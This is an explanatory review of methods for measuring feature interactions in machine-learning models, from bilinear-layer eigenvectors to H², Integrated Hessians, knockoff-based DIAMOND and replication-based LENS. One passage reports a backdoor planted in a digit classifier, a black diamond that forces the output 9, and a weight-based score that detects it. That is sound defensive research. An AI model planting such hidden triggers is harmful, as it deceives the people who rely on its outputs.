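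A single bilinear layer has no interactions above pairwise order. Without biases, it has no linear terms either, so an input and its negative give the same output. Adding a constant input of 1 gives the layer both linear terms and a constant term.

The matrix is exact but can be too large to read. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Pearce and colleagues therefore decompose the matrix into eigenvectors, which turns the output into a sum of squares:

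xᵀQx = λ1(v1 · x)² + λ2(v2 · x)² + ….

Each eigenvector v is a pattern over the inputs, and its eigenvalue λ determines how strongly a match raises or lowers the output. For the function x1x2, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and the patterns are proportional to x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. This decomposition is the identity that lets an ordinary network approximate a product from two squares.

A single pattern can summarise many interactions. In the term λ(v · x)², the coefficient of xixj is 2λvivj, so one picture with 784 values determines all 306,936 pairwise coefficients of that term. A model with a separate heat map for each pair would be unreadable at this size. Eigenvectors are useful only if a few of them account for most of the network's output, which depends on what the network has learned.

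### Patterns in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits, then decomposed the matrix for each digit into eigenvectors. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were appreciably large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues matched its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched its lower part. The strongest eigenvectors were also similar between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

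Describing a pattern as a "top stroke" is a matter of judgement, but two experiments tested the patterns more directly. One used a puzzle in which a network labels an image as true if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. An earlier team had worked out this rule from an ordinary network by combining several methods, with access to the data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector measured similarity to the hidden picture. Their method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network, so they solved an easier version of the puzzle.

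The other experiment used the patterns to cause errors. The eigenvectors showed that networks trained without added noise had learned to rely on pixels near the edge of the image, which are lit in fewer than 1% of the examples. Changing only those pixels made the network misclassify many digits, and the researchers designed the change from the weights alone, without running the network.

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, tested whether bilinear layers separate interactions that share features. Their target function was the sum of two interactions, one between feature groups 1 and 2 and the other between groups 2 and 3. In the bilinear network, each active unit contributed to only one of the interactions. In the ReLU network, most units had substantial weights for all three groups. Such mixing leads NID's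 greedy pass to report a single larger interaction. Liu and colleagues had assumed instead that networks naturally separate interactions in their first layer. Their networks had a penalty on weights, which may explain the difference.

Nema and colleagues sorted the units in the two networks by different rules, so the counts are not fully comparable. Deleting units gave better evidence. In the bilinear network, they could remove almost all of the interaction between groups 1 and 2 while keeping more than 90% of the accuracy on the other interaction. In the ReLU network, the two declined together. But the target was exactly the kind of function a bilinear layer computes, and Nema and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks with a similar algebraic structure.

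### Negation in a language model

In a language model, a bilinear layer receives internal values computed by earlier layers instead of the words themselves, so a matrix of interactions between those values has little meaning on its own. Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a model's internal values. Each set of internal values is approximately a sum of a few of these directions, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "negative sentiment".

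A six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, contained a small circuit that handles phrases like "not bad". One output direction becomes active after negations and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. The matrix for this direction contained strong positive interactions between negation directions and negative-sentiment directions. Neither kind of direction had much effect alone, so the circuit works like an AND gate. Two of the matrix's eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stood out from the rest. An approximation from the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the true activity of the output direction, and 0.76 when that activity was high.

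Pearce and colleagues say they chose this circuit because it was a clear example. They also examined many output directions in three models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a direction was active, an approximation using only its strongest eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true value. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most directions. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance, so a single eigenvector often captures the main tendency but misses much of the detail.

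The results also depended on the dictionary. When the researchers trained an autoencoder 16 times longer, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed and the language model's weights stayed the same. The layer's interactions were equally exact in both cases, but better directions made them easier to summarise. Because an autoencoder learns from data, this analysis no longer relies on the weights alone.

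### Several bilinear layers

As in a cross network, each further bilinear layer multiplies the products again, which creates higher-order interactions that don't appear in any single layer's matrix. With constant inputs included, L layers can produce terms of degree up to 2^L. Three layers can therefore reach degree 8, and a general polynomial of that degree in 256 inputs has about 500 trillion coefficients. The layers' weights determine all of these coefficients, but there are too many for anyone to read.

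Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, therefore simplify the whole network at once. Their algorithm finds the directions in each layer that matter most to the final output and removes the others. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers from street photographs, it removed about 70% of the directions without reducing accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately would have missed this, because it gave an effective number of 83 to 229 directions at four points in the network, compared with 2 to 13 with the whole-network algorithm.

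The simplified network was only mildly nonlinear. About 90% of the weight in the first two layers' interaction matrices was on products with the constant input, which are linear terms. Most of the interactions arose in the last layer, so the network behaved much like a single bilinear layer. The small difference in accuracy between three layers (85.4%) and one (83.8%) supports this. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about networks whose interactions build up over many layers, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be harder to interpret.

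Some questions about a deep network can be answered without listing its interactions. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares two multilayer bilinear networks by calculating how similar their outputs would be on average over random, normally distributed inputs. The calculation uses the weights, one layer at a time, without writing out the full polynomial. The similarity score is 1 only if the two functions are the same up to a positive scale factor.

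The researchers tested the score on a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker adds during training. A house-number classifier was trained to output 9 whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. The rule worked 96% of the time, but on normal images the network's outputs were almost the same before and after the attack. Comparing those outputs scored 0.09, where a larger number means a clearer separation. The weight-based score reached 0.24, and 0.43 when the researchers considered only the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images that contained the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger in advance.

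This is an advantage of weights over test data, since the weights contain a rule even if no test image activates it. However, the comparison needed a copy of the network from before the attack, and it did not identify the pixels in the trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrated detecting changes more thoroughly than explaining them. The backdoor test used a network with only one bilinear layer, although they also applied the score to a two-layer language model.

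### Which networks can be read

Bilinear layers have performed almost as well as standard layers in the sizes tested so far. The usual alternative in language models is SwiGLU, which also multiplies two weighted sums but first passes one of them through a smooth activation. In Pearce and colleagues' six-layer model, the loss after the same amount of data was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. After the same training time, it was 1.337 and 1.336. SwiGLU needed about 6% less data to reach the same loss. On house numbers, Dooms and colleagues' bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks with the same number of layers.

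Standard attention, the step in a language model that combines information from different words, is not a polynomial, so making the whole model readable in this way means replacing attention too. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tried this with models of about 500 million parameters. Bilinear layers performed about as well as SwiGLU, and replacing attention as well required about 4% more data to reach the same loss. But the new attention had about 10% more parameters, and smaller models did much worse with the replacements. Riggs estimates that the new attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention.

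Few deployed models have this form. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated layers such as SwiGLU remain the default, no equivalent interaction matrix exists for a layer with a nonlinear activation, and a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. However, Pearce and colleagues had already converted the layers of TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, to bilinear ones. SwiGLU's activation multiplies its input z by a sigmoid of βz, which becomes a constant 1/2 when β is 0. They gradually reduced β to 0 while training the model on another 400 million tokens of text, which raised the loss by about 0.05. The resulting matrices describe the converted model, whose interactions may differ from those of the original.

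Another option is to leave the model unchanged and fit a separate, readable model to its activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) does this with autoencoders whose components are quadratic, so their weights reveal curved structures in a language model's activations. The autoencoder's weights show how the language model represents information, but not how its layers combine it.

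For a single bilinear layer applied to meaningful features, the matrix gives every interaction coefficient exactly, so it is false that nobody can read the interactions of such a network. With more layers or internal inputs, the weights still determine the interactions exactly, but a reader needs a good summary to understand them. For ordinary ReLU networks, the weights provide a useful ranking of likely interactions but cannot confirm any of them. To confirm one, a reader must compute which units switch on or off between two inputs, and comparing the network's predictions is just as easy.

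## Measuring interactions from a model's predictions

A mixed difference needs only four predictions, but it covers just one step in each of two features, with all other features held at one set of values. To score the pair as a whole, a method has to combine many mixed differences. The main methods differ in which inputs they give the model and how they combine its predictions.

### Partial dependence and H²

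Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built their score, H², from partial dependence, which is an average prediction. To find a model's partial dependence on age and income at age 40 and income 50,000, write those two values into every row of the data, leave the rest of each row alone, and average the predictions. Repeating this for other values gives a surface F12. Changing only one feature gives a curve, F1 or F2. After shifting the surface and both curves to have mean zero, the score is

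H² = Σ (F12 − F1 − F2)² / Σ F12²,

where both sums run over the rows of the data. If the two features do not interact, F12 equals F1 + F2 and the score is zero. Otherwise, H² is roughly the share of the pair's joint effect that no sum of two curves can reproduce.

The score can be computed from data and predictions alone, but it takes many predictions. With N rows, each surface has N points, and each point averages N predictions. For 1,000 rows and 50 features, the 1,225 surfaces and 50 curves take about 1.3 billion predictions. Analysts often use a random sample of rows instead, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out that this can make the estimate unstable. Friedman and Popescu first use a version of H² that tests whether a feature interacts with any other, so that only the features found to interact need pairwise tests. Another version tests for three-way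 interactions by subtracting the pair surfaces from a three-feature surface.

Descriptions of H² disagree about its range. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) gives it as 0 to 1, while the survival analysis guide warns that it can exceed 1. Correlation explains the difference. Take f = (x1 − x2)², where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Then

H² = (1 + ρ²) / (2(1 − ρ)²),

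which is 0.5 when ρ = 0 but 2.5 when ρ = 0.5. The correlation keeps x1 and x2 close together, so the whole function varies little across the data, while the part that H² counts as interaction varies more. On a grid that weights the two features independently, H² cannot exceed 1.

### How the denominator reverses a ranking

H² divides by the variation of the whole surface, which includes the main effects. Strong main effects therefore lower the score even if the interaction stays the same. Suppose a model predicts house prices in thousands of dollars, and each feature has two equally common values, low and high. These invented predictions compare floor area and location, which matter a great deal, with two features that hardly matter:

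| Pair | Both low | First high | Second high | Both high | Main-effect variance | Interaction variance | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, location | 100 | 300 | 200 | 440 | 15,700 | 100 | 0.006 |
| Two minor features | 262 | 259 | 259 | 260 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The mixed difference is 40 for the first pair and 4 for the second. After subtracting row and column means, every cell is 10 or −10 for the first pair and 1 or −1 for the second, so the interaction variances are 100 and 1. But H² is 100/15,800 (about 0.006) for the first pair and 1/1.5 (about 0.67) for the second. H² therefore ranks the second pair's $4,000 interaction far above the first pair's $40,000 interaction.

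Gao and Sun prove that H² ranks two pairs in the wrong order exactly when the pair with the stronger interaction also has the larger ratio of main-effect variance to interaction variance. In the table, these ratios are 157 and 0.5. A better fit does not necessarily solve the problem. In their example, the true function is 10x1 + x1x2, each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the fitted model adds a small error εx3x4. The true pair, x1 and x2, has an H² of 1/101. The false pair, x3 and x4, has an H² of 1 however small ε becomes, because the model contains no main effects for those features.

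In practice, H² can give high scores to pairs of irrelevant features. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) fitted boosted trees to the Friedman benchmark, where only x1 and x2 interact. H² scored the pairs (x8, x9) and (x7, x10) highest, though none of these four features affects the outcome. Across 96 runs on boosted trees, Gao and Sun found that 88% of the false pairs in H²'s top 15 consisted of two irrelevant features.

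Friedman and Popescu had warned that H² does not necessarily reflect how much an interaction matters to the model's overall variation. They wanted a score that could also uncover weak interactions. For people interested only in influential ones, they suggested dividing by the variation of the whole model instead. That denominator is the same for every pair, so the ranking depends only on the numerator. H² measures how far a pair's joint effect departs from additivity relative to the size of that effect, so it is a poor guide to which interactions matter most.

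### The energy of the residual table

Gao and Sun drop the denominator, as Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) did earlier in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. Gao and Sun compute partial dependence on a grid, subtract the row and column means, and take the weighted average of the squared cells, which they call the energy of the residual table. In the house-price example, the energies are 100 and 1. Main effects cannot dilute the energy, because adding any function of a single feature to the model leaves every pair's energy unchanged.

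The grid size also determines the number of predictions needed. With 12 values per feature, a pair has 144 cells, and averaging each cell over 3,000 rows takes 432,000 predictions. Ranking all pairs of 50 features takes about 530 million predictions. At the roughly 7 million predictions per second that Gao and Sun report on one graphics processor, this would take a little over a minute.

If the energy is nonzero, the model contains an interaction between the two features, because an average of additive tables is itself additive. The energy can be zero even when the model contains an interaction, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the average, as they do for x1x2x3 when each feature is equally likely to be −1 or 1. H² can miss the same interactions because it starts from the same averaged surface. Li and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging the sizes of the mixed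 differences.

### Archipelago's substitutions

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced in *How does this interaction affect me?*, explains one prediction at a time. It takes the input to explain, called the target, and a reference input, or baseline, that stands for the absence of information. For each pair, its detector, ArchDetect, works as follows:

1. Set all the other features to their target values.
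2. Compute the mixed difference as the two features move from their baseline values to their target values, divide it by the lengths of both steps, and square it.
3. Repeat with all the other features at their baseline values.
4. Average the two results.

Squaring before averaging prevents interactions of opposite sign from cancelling. For example, take the function x1x2x3, with a target of all 1s and a baseline of all −1s. The mixed difference of x1 and x2 is 4 when x3 is 1 and −4 when x3 is −1. Dividing by the product of the step lengths (2 × 2) gives 1 and −1. Both squares are 1, so the score is 1.

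ArchDetect needs few predictions because it tests each pair of features under only two settings of the other features. With 50 features, each at either its target or its baseline value, the other 48 have 2^48 possible settings. Many pairs also share predictions, so explaining one row with p features takes only p² + p + 2 predictions. For 50 features, that is 2,552 per row, or about 7.7 million for 3,000 rows.

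Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on formulas with 40 features, where it separated interacting from non-interacting pairs perfectly. One formula included an AND that is true only when 20 features all have their target values. Any two of those features visibly interact only when the other 18 match their targets, which happens in one of 262,144 random settings. Rival methods scored close to chance on this formula, but ArchDetect always tests a setting where those 18 match. Tsang and colleagues chose the formulas to suit the two settings ArchDetect tests, so the results show what the design can detect more than how well it performs in general.

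ArchDetect can also fail when an interaction depends on a mixture of target and baseline values. Let the output be 1 if x1 and x2 have their target values while x3 and x4 have their baseline values, and −1 otherwise. ArchDetect finds the pair x1, x2 when x3 and x4 are at baseline, and the pair x3, x4 when x1 and x2 are at target. It gives the other four pairs a score of zero, so it splits a four-way interaction into two pairs. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures do not create interactions of more than three features. This is plausible when the baseline is a blank, but less so when it is an ordinary value such as average income.

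Archipelago's other component, ArchAttribute, measures the total change in the prediction when a whole group of features moves from baseline to target. For x1 + x2, moving both features from 0 to 1 gives 2, although they do not interact. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) note in *Explaining Explanations* that ArchAttribute measures a group's total contribution, and that only ArchDetect measures non-additivity.

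### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues replace the four corners with derivatives along a path. Their starting point is Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a prediction among individual features. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, and credits each feature with its average slope along the way multiplied by its change. That credit is itself a function of the input. Applying the method a second time gives the part of feature i's credit that depends on feature j:

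Γij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) ∫∫ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xi∂xj dα dβ,

where α and β both run from 0 to 1. The second derivatives of a function form a matrix known as the Hessian, hence the name Integrated Hessians.

For f = x1x2, with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,1), the mixed second derivative is 1 and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so Γ12 and Γ21 are both 1/4. Each feature also has a self-term of 1/4, and the four terms add up to 1, the change in the prediction. The mixed difference assigns this whole change to the interaction, while Integrated Hessians puts half of it in the self-terms, as if it were main effects. Its values are useful for comparing pairs of features, but they are not mixed differences.

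The method needs a model with usable derivatives, which rules out decision trees. It computes second derivatives at sampled points along the path. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were always enough and that about 50 often sufficed. A user can check whether a given number is enough by comparing the sum of all the terms with the change in the prediction. Sampling the path also detects interactions that the Hessian at the input alone would miss. For example, a network that computes XOR can be flat at all four corners and change only between them.

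### The problem with ReLU

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, within each. Every second derivative inside a region is therefore zero. The slopes change only at the boundaries, where the second derivative does not exist, and a sampled point almost never lands exactly on a boundary. For max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0), the mixed difference from (0,0) to (1,1) is 1, but Integrated Hessians would sample only second derivatives of zero and give an interaction of zero.

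Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus,

log(1 + exp(βz)) / β,

where β here sets the sharpness of the bend. No retraining is necessary. The second derivative of softplus is a bump centred on the old crease, with a height of β/4 and an area of 1. The sampled points now fall on a region where the slope changes gradually. In the example, the interaction value becomes about 0.17 when β is 10 and stays near that level as β increases.

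Replacing ReLU with softplus changes the network the user trained. Each softplus unit differs from the ReLU it replaces by up to 0.69/β, and this difference can create interactions. For example, the unit max(x1 + x2 + 5, 0) is additive when both features lie between −1 and 1. With softplus and β = 1, its mixed difference between −1 and 1 is 0.036 instead of zero. With β = 10 it is practically zero, but the sharper bend requires more sample points. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues' upper bound on the number of sample points grows with β².

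To justify the replacement, they cite a proof that it barely changes a network's outputs or its single-feature attributions. The proof does not directly cover interactions, which depend on the curvature that the replacement introduces. In a more relevant simulation of their own, they trained a ReLU network on a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features. They added noise to the interactions in the order that each method ranked them and retrained the network each time, so a better ranking should raise the error faster. Integrated Hessians beat ArchDetect and Neural Interaction Detection on all five types of interaction tested, including products and maxima. The replacement therefore preserved enough information to rank the strong interactions in that network. To check an important pair in another network, a user can compute the mixed difference in the original ReLU version.

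### Inputs that never occur

All these methods evaluate the model on inputs that nobody has observed. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data and lie between 0 and 1. The functions x1 + x2 and 2 × min(x1, x2) then give the same prediction for every training row, so a network could learn either one. The first is additive, but the second has a mixed difference of 2 from (0,0) to (1,1), because it is zero at (1,0) and (0,1), two combinations that never occur. An interaction score would describe the network correctly in both cases, but the interaction in the second function would not affect any prediction for a realistic input.

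*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that H² inherits this problem from partial dependence, and Inglis and colleagues warn that correlated features can inflate the score. Researchers still use H² with that caveat, as in the physics study *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026). The residual energy has the same problem because computing it involves evaluating the model on the same kinds of inputs.

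The methods create different kinds of unrealistic inputs. Partial dependence changes two features and keeps the rest of a real row, so a one-bedroom house may be given the floor area of a mansion. ArchDetect's second setting leaves only two features at their real values. Integrated Hessians uses intermediate points, where a yes-or-no feature such as smoking may equal 0.3. An analyst can check how many training rows lie near the inputs used to compute a large score. If there are none, the interaction reflects how the model extrapolates.

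### What the reference value changes

H² and the residual energy average over the data and need no baseline. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians need one, and changing it can completely change their results. For example, the mixed difference for max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0) at the input (1, 1) is 1 when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, which is also correct, because the unit is additive between that baseline and the input.

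A feature that already equals its baseline value cannot show any interaction, because replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. If the baseline is the average income, an applicant with exactly that income will have no interactions involving income, even if the model relies on them heavily for everyone else. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the user is comparing an applicant with, for instance, the average applicant or the poorest one.

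Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any single choice. Janizek and colleagues tested this on synthetic data made of pairwise products. They compared two single baselines, one with every feature at its minimum and one chosen at random, with two averages over many baselines. Both averages identified the interactions better than either single baseline, and drawing the baselines from the training data worked best. Averaging works well for ranking interactions, but a single meaningful baseline may be better for explaining why one applicant was treated differently from another.

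### The 2026 ranking comparison

Gao and Sun compared several scores on twelve functions with known interactions: the Friedman benchmark, a smooth function, and the ten functions from the 2018 test of Neural Interaction Detection. They used 10,000 examples per function and 32 random seeds. Recall in the top 15 is the share of the pairs that truly interact that a score ranks among its first 15.

| Model | Score | Recall in the top 15 | Average precision |
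|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Residual energy | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Boosted trees | TreeSHAP | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Boosted trees | H² | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Residual energy | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | Integrated Hessians | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | Neural Interaction Detection | 0.67 | 0.62 |

TreeSHAP calculates interaction scores from the structure of the trees, so it works only for tree models. Residual energy did about as well on the trees without using their structure, and it matched Integrated Hessians on the networks without using derivatives. Archipelago's reference implementation reached a recall of 0.77.

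H² and the residual energy were computed from the same fitted trees and grids, so the gap between 0.48 and 0.88 comes from the denominator in H². In one run on a function with ten true pairs, those pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them ranked in the top 15 by H². The other ten in the top 15 were pairs of irrelevant features, with energies at least four orders of magnitude below the weakest true pair's.

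The networks in this comparison used softplus from the start of training, so the 0.94 for Integrated Hessians measures how well the method works on smooth networks. The comparison does not test replacing ReLU with softplus.

### What a high rank shows

The comparison scores each ranking against the generating function, but the methods measure a fitted model. A true pair can rank highly only if the model has learned its interaction and the score detects it. The recall of 0.95 therefore shows that the networks had learned nearly all of the pairs that counted as true. Neural Interaction Detection reached only 0.67 on the same networks, so the networks had learned most of the pairs it missed, but it failed to detect them from the weights.

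A low rank is harder to interpret, since the model may not have learned the interaction or the score may have missed it. The labels can also be misleading, because the benchmark counts a pair as true if both features appear in the same term of the formula, however weakly they interact. Gao and Sun calculated the strengths directly from the ten functions of the 2018 test and found that 40 of the 104 pairs counted as true had a strength below 2% of the function's standard deviation. Two of those 40 do not interact at all over the range of the inputs. An exact measurement of a perfect model would rank such pairs near the bottom, which would lower its benchmark result.

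Conversely, if a network uses a correlated feature in place of the true one, a high score for that pair describes the network correctly but counts as an error. To test only how well a score measures interactions in a function, a researcher can apply it to a formula instead of a trained model, as Tsang and colleagues did with ArchDetect. Nothing is learned, so any mistake comes from the score or the labels.

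## Deciding which detected interactions are real

A fitted model contains some interaction between nearly every pair of features, because training also fits the noise in the data. A ranking of pairs therefore needs a cutoff. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would report about 61 interactions even if none were real.

Biologists may have the budget to test about 10 gene interactions in experiments, but not 100 or 1,000, says the biomedical engineer Yang Lu in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*. Methods that choose a cutoff therefore try to limit the false discovery proportion, the share of reported pairs that are not real. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over many datasets.

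Researchers have set the cutoff by retraining the model without the pair, by adding fake features for comparison, and by checking whether a second model learns the same interaction from separate data.

### Refitting without the pair

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, measure how much the prediction error rises when they retrain a model without certain features. If Δj is the rise without feature j, Δk the rise without feature k, and Δjk the rise without both, the score is

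Δj + Δk − Δjk.

In the function x1 + x2 + x1x2, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, all three terms have variance 1. Removing x1 from a perfect model removes the terms x1 and x1x2, so the squared error rises by 2. Removing x2 instead also raises it by 2. Removing both features raises it by 3, so the score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, the variance of the interaction. If the function were just x1 + x2, the score would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

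Little and colleagues compute the score separately for each test row, which gives a confidence interval around the average. They report a pair if its interval excludes zero. In data for predicting how acceptable a car is, for example, the pair "4 people" and "low safety" had a high score, but its interval included zero.

With 50 features, this approach needs 1,276 models: one with all the features, 50 that each leave out one feature and 1,225 that each leave out two. A faster version trains 10,000 small models, each on a random 20% of the rows and 20% of the features. To predict without a given pair, it averages the predictions of the small models trained without either feature. On 1,000 rows with 100 features, this took 39 seconds, compared with 738 seconds for full retraining.

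Correlated features distort the score. If x1 and x2 are nearly identical, a model can do without either one but not without both, so the score is strongly negative. Little and colleagues suggest using negative scores to find important features that are correlated. But the score can also be negative when the features interact. If the outcome is x1x2 and the features are nearly identical, a model without x1 can approximate the outcome with x2².

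Dependence between features can also produce a positive score without an interaction. One of the strongest pairs in the car data was "4 doors" and "5+ doors", but the data cannot contain an interaction between them because no car belongs to both categories. For example, suppose that two, three, four and five or more doors are equally common, and that the model has a column for each category except two doors. Suppose also that the outcome is 1 for cars with at least four doors and 0 for the rest, which makes it the sum of the "4 doors" and "5+ doors" columns. Removing either of these columns raises the squared error by 1/8, and removing both raises it by 1/6, so the score is 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/6 = 1/12.

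Refitting can also show how large a score can become by chance. An analyst can simulate outcomes from an additive model, refit the original type of model to them many times, and compare the resulting H² values with the original. With B refits, the estimated probability of a chance result can't fall below 1/(B + 1). Gao and Sun calculate that keeping three of 1,225 pairs, with a strict correction for testing so many, would take about 63,000 refits, or five days on one graphics processor.

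### Comparison with knockoffs

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, avoid repeated refitting by adding features that cannot help. Their method, DIAMOND, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, creates a synthetic copy of every feature, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the original features but carry no extra information about the outcome. An interaction that involves a knockoff is therefore false. DIAMOND works as follows:

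1. Train a model on the original features and their knockoffs together.
2. Score every pair with an existing measure, such as Integrated Hessians.
3. Subtract the part of each score that the importance of the two individual features can predict.
4. At each possible cutoff, estimate the number of false pairs as the number with one knockoff minus the number with two. Divide this by the number of original pairs.
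5. Choose the cutoff that keeps the most pairs while the estimated false share stays within a target, such as 20%.

The subtraction in step 4 makes the counts comparable. With 30 features, there are 435 original pairs, 870 pairs that combine a feature with another feature's knockoff, and 435 pairs of knockoffs. Since 870 − 435 = 435, the estimated number of false pairs matches the number of original pairs if all scores are random. If a cutoff keeps 20 original pairs, 5 pairs with one knockoff, and 1 pair with two, the estimated false share is (5 − 1)/20 = 20%.

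Step 3 is necessary because existing interaction scores tend to be higher for two individually important features, even if they don't interact. Knockoffs aren't individually important, so without this step they would rank too low for a fair comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on the ten functions from the 2018 test of Neural Interaction Detection, with 20 irrelevant features added. The false discovery rate stayed within the 20% target for every type of model, including networks, transformers and boosted trees. When they left out step 3, the rate exceeded the target. They also found that DIAMOND tends to overestimate the share of false discoveries, so it misses some true interactions.

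DIAMOND still met the target when the researchers replaced the knockoffs with shuffled copies of each feature, which they describe as invalid knockoffs. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the simulated features appear to have been independent, and shuffled copies of independent features are valid knockoffs. Shuffling causes problems when features are correlated, because it destroys the correlations.

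On real data, the researchers compared DIAMOND's results with earlier biological research. In a study of 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit-fly embryos, three of the top five pairs from a neural network and all five from a transformer were on a list of known physical interactions. In data from 442 patients with diabetes, three types of model showed an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides, a fat in the blood. But the studies that Chen and colleagues cite to support this pair mainly link each measurement to diabetes, which is evidence of main effects.

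Chen and colleagues explain some other pairs as transitive: if feature 1 interacts with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, then features 1 and 3 may appear to interact. However, the definition of an interaction does not imply this. In x1x2 + x2x3, for example, x1 and x3 do not interact. Such a pair may instead appear because the model uses correlated features in place of each other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DIAMOND cannot separate direct interactions from transitive ones.

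### Replication in a second model

Gao and Sun's own method, LENS, counts an interaction as real if the same learning algorithm finds it again in independent data, at a strength that matters. It needs only two models, however many features there are:

1. Split the data into three parts, and train one model on each of the first two.
2. For every pair, compute the first model's residual table, which contains only the interaction. Rank the pairs by the strength of this table.
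3. Compute the same table for the second model, using rows from the third part of the data.
4. Multiply the two tables cell by cell, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared cells in the first table. This ratio measures how much of the first model's pattern the second model reproduces.
5. Multiply the ratio by the interaction's strength in the first model. Keep the pair if the result is significantly above a minimum, after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

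The ratio compares patterns as well as strengths. In the earlier table of six predictions, an extra 40 in the last row created the interaction. If a second model has the same pattern at half the strength, the ratio is 0.5. If the second model instead has the extra 40 in the first row, the interaction is equally strong but the ratio is −0.5, so the pattern does not replicate.

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor-insurance policies, using boosted trees to predict how often drivers make claims. Nine features, such as the driver's age and the car's brand, gave 36 pairs. In the first of five random splits, two of the strongest pairs had very different results (strengths are on the logarithmic scale of the claim rate):

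| Pair | Strength in the first model | Minimum to reproduce | Strength reproduced | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 0.151 | 0.038 | 0.118 | 78% |
| Vehicle age and region | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 3% |

The first interaction came mostly from new cars of one brand, B12, which had 0.45 claims per policy-year. No other brand's new cars had more than 0.19, and older B12 cars had only 0.08. Both models found this pattern. For the interaction between vehicle age and region, both models had learned a separate correction for new cars in each region. These corrections were similar in size, but the two models disagreed on most of them. Some regions had only a few hundred new cars in each part of the data, so the models had probably fitted noise.

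Eleven pairs passed in at least four of the five splits. They included all eight pairs that either of two earlier actuarial studies had reported. Those studies used the same public data, so the agreement supports the method but does not confirm the interactions in new data. On two credit datasets with 253 pairs each, LENS kept on average only two pairs in one and five in the other, and the lists changed greatly from split to split.

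The drawback of splitting the data is that each model gets only a third of it. With 20,000 insurance policies per model, LENS kept 6.6 pairs on average, compared with 12 when each model had about 184,000.

### Who decides what matters

Replication alone is not enough, because two models can make the same mistake. Suppose the true function is ax1 + bx2, where each feature is −1 or 1, and a small tree splits on x2 only when x1 = 1. It predicts −a when x1 = −1 and a + bx2 when x1 = 1, which equals

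ax1 + (b/2)x2 + (b/2)x1x2.

The tree has an interaction that the true function lacks, and another tree of the same shape would reproduce it. LENS therefore sets a minimum strength, the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions.

Gao and Sun chose the 2% floor using pilot runs that they left out of their results. It was the smallest value they tried at which LENS, with both trees and networks, reported a pair in fewer than one in ten runs without interactions and recovered a simple design exactly in at least 95% of runs. With a 1% floor, LENS on boosted trees reported a pair in a third of the runs without interactions. An analyst can set a different floor, such as a 1% change in an insurance claim rate.

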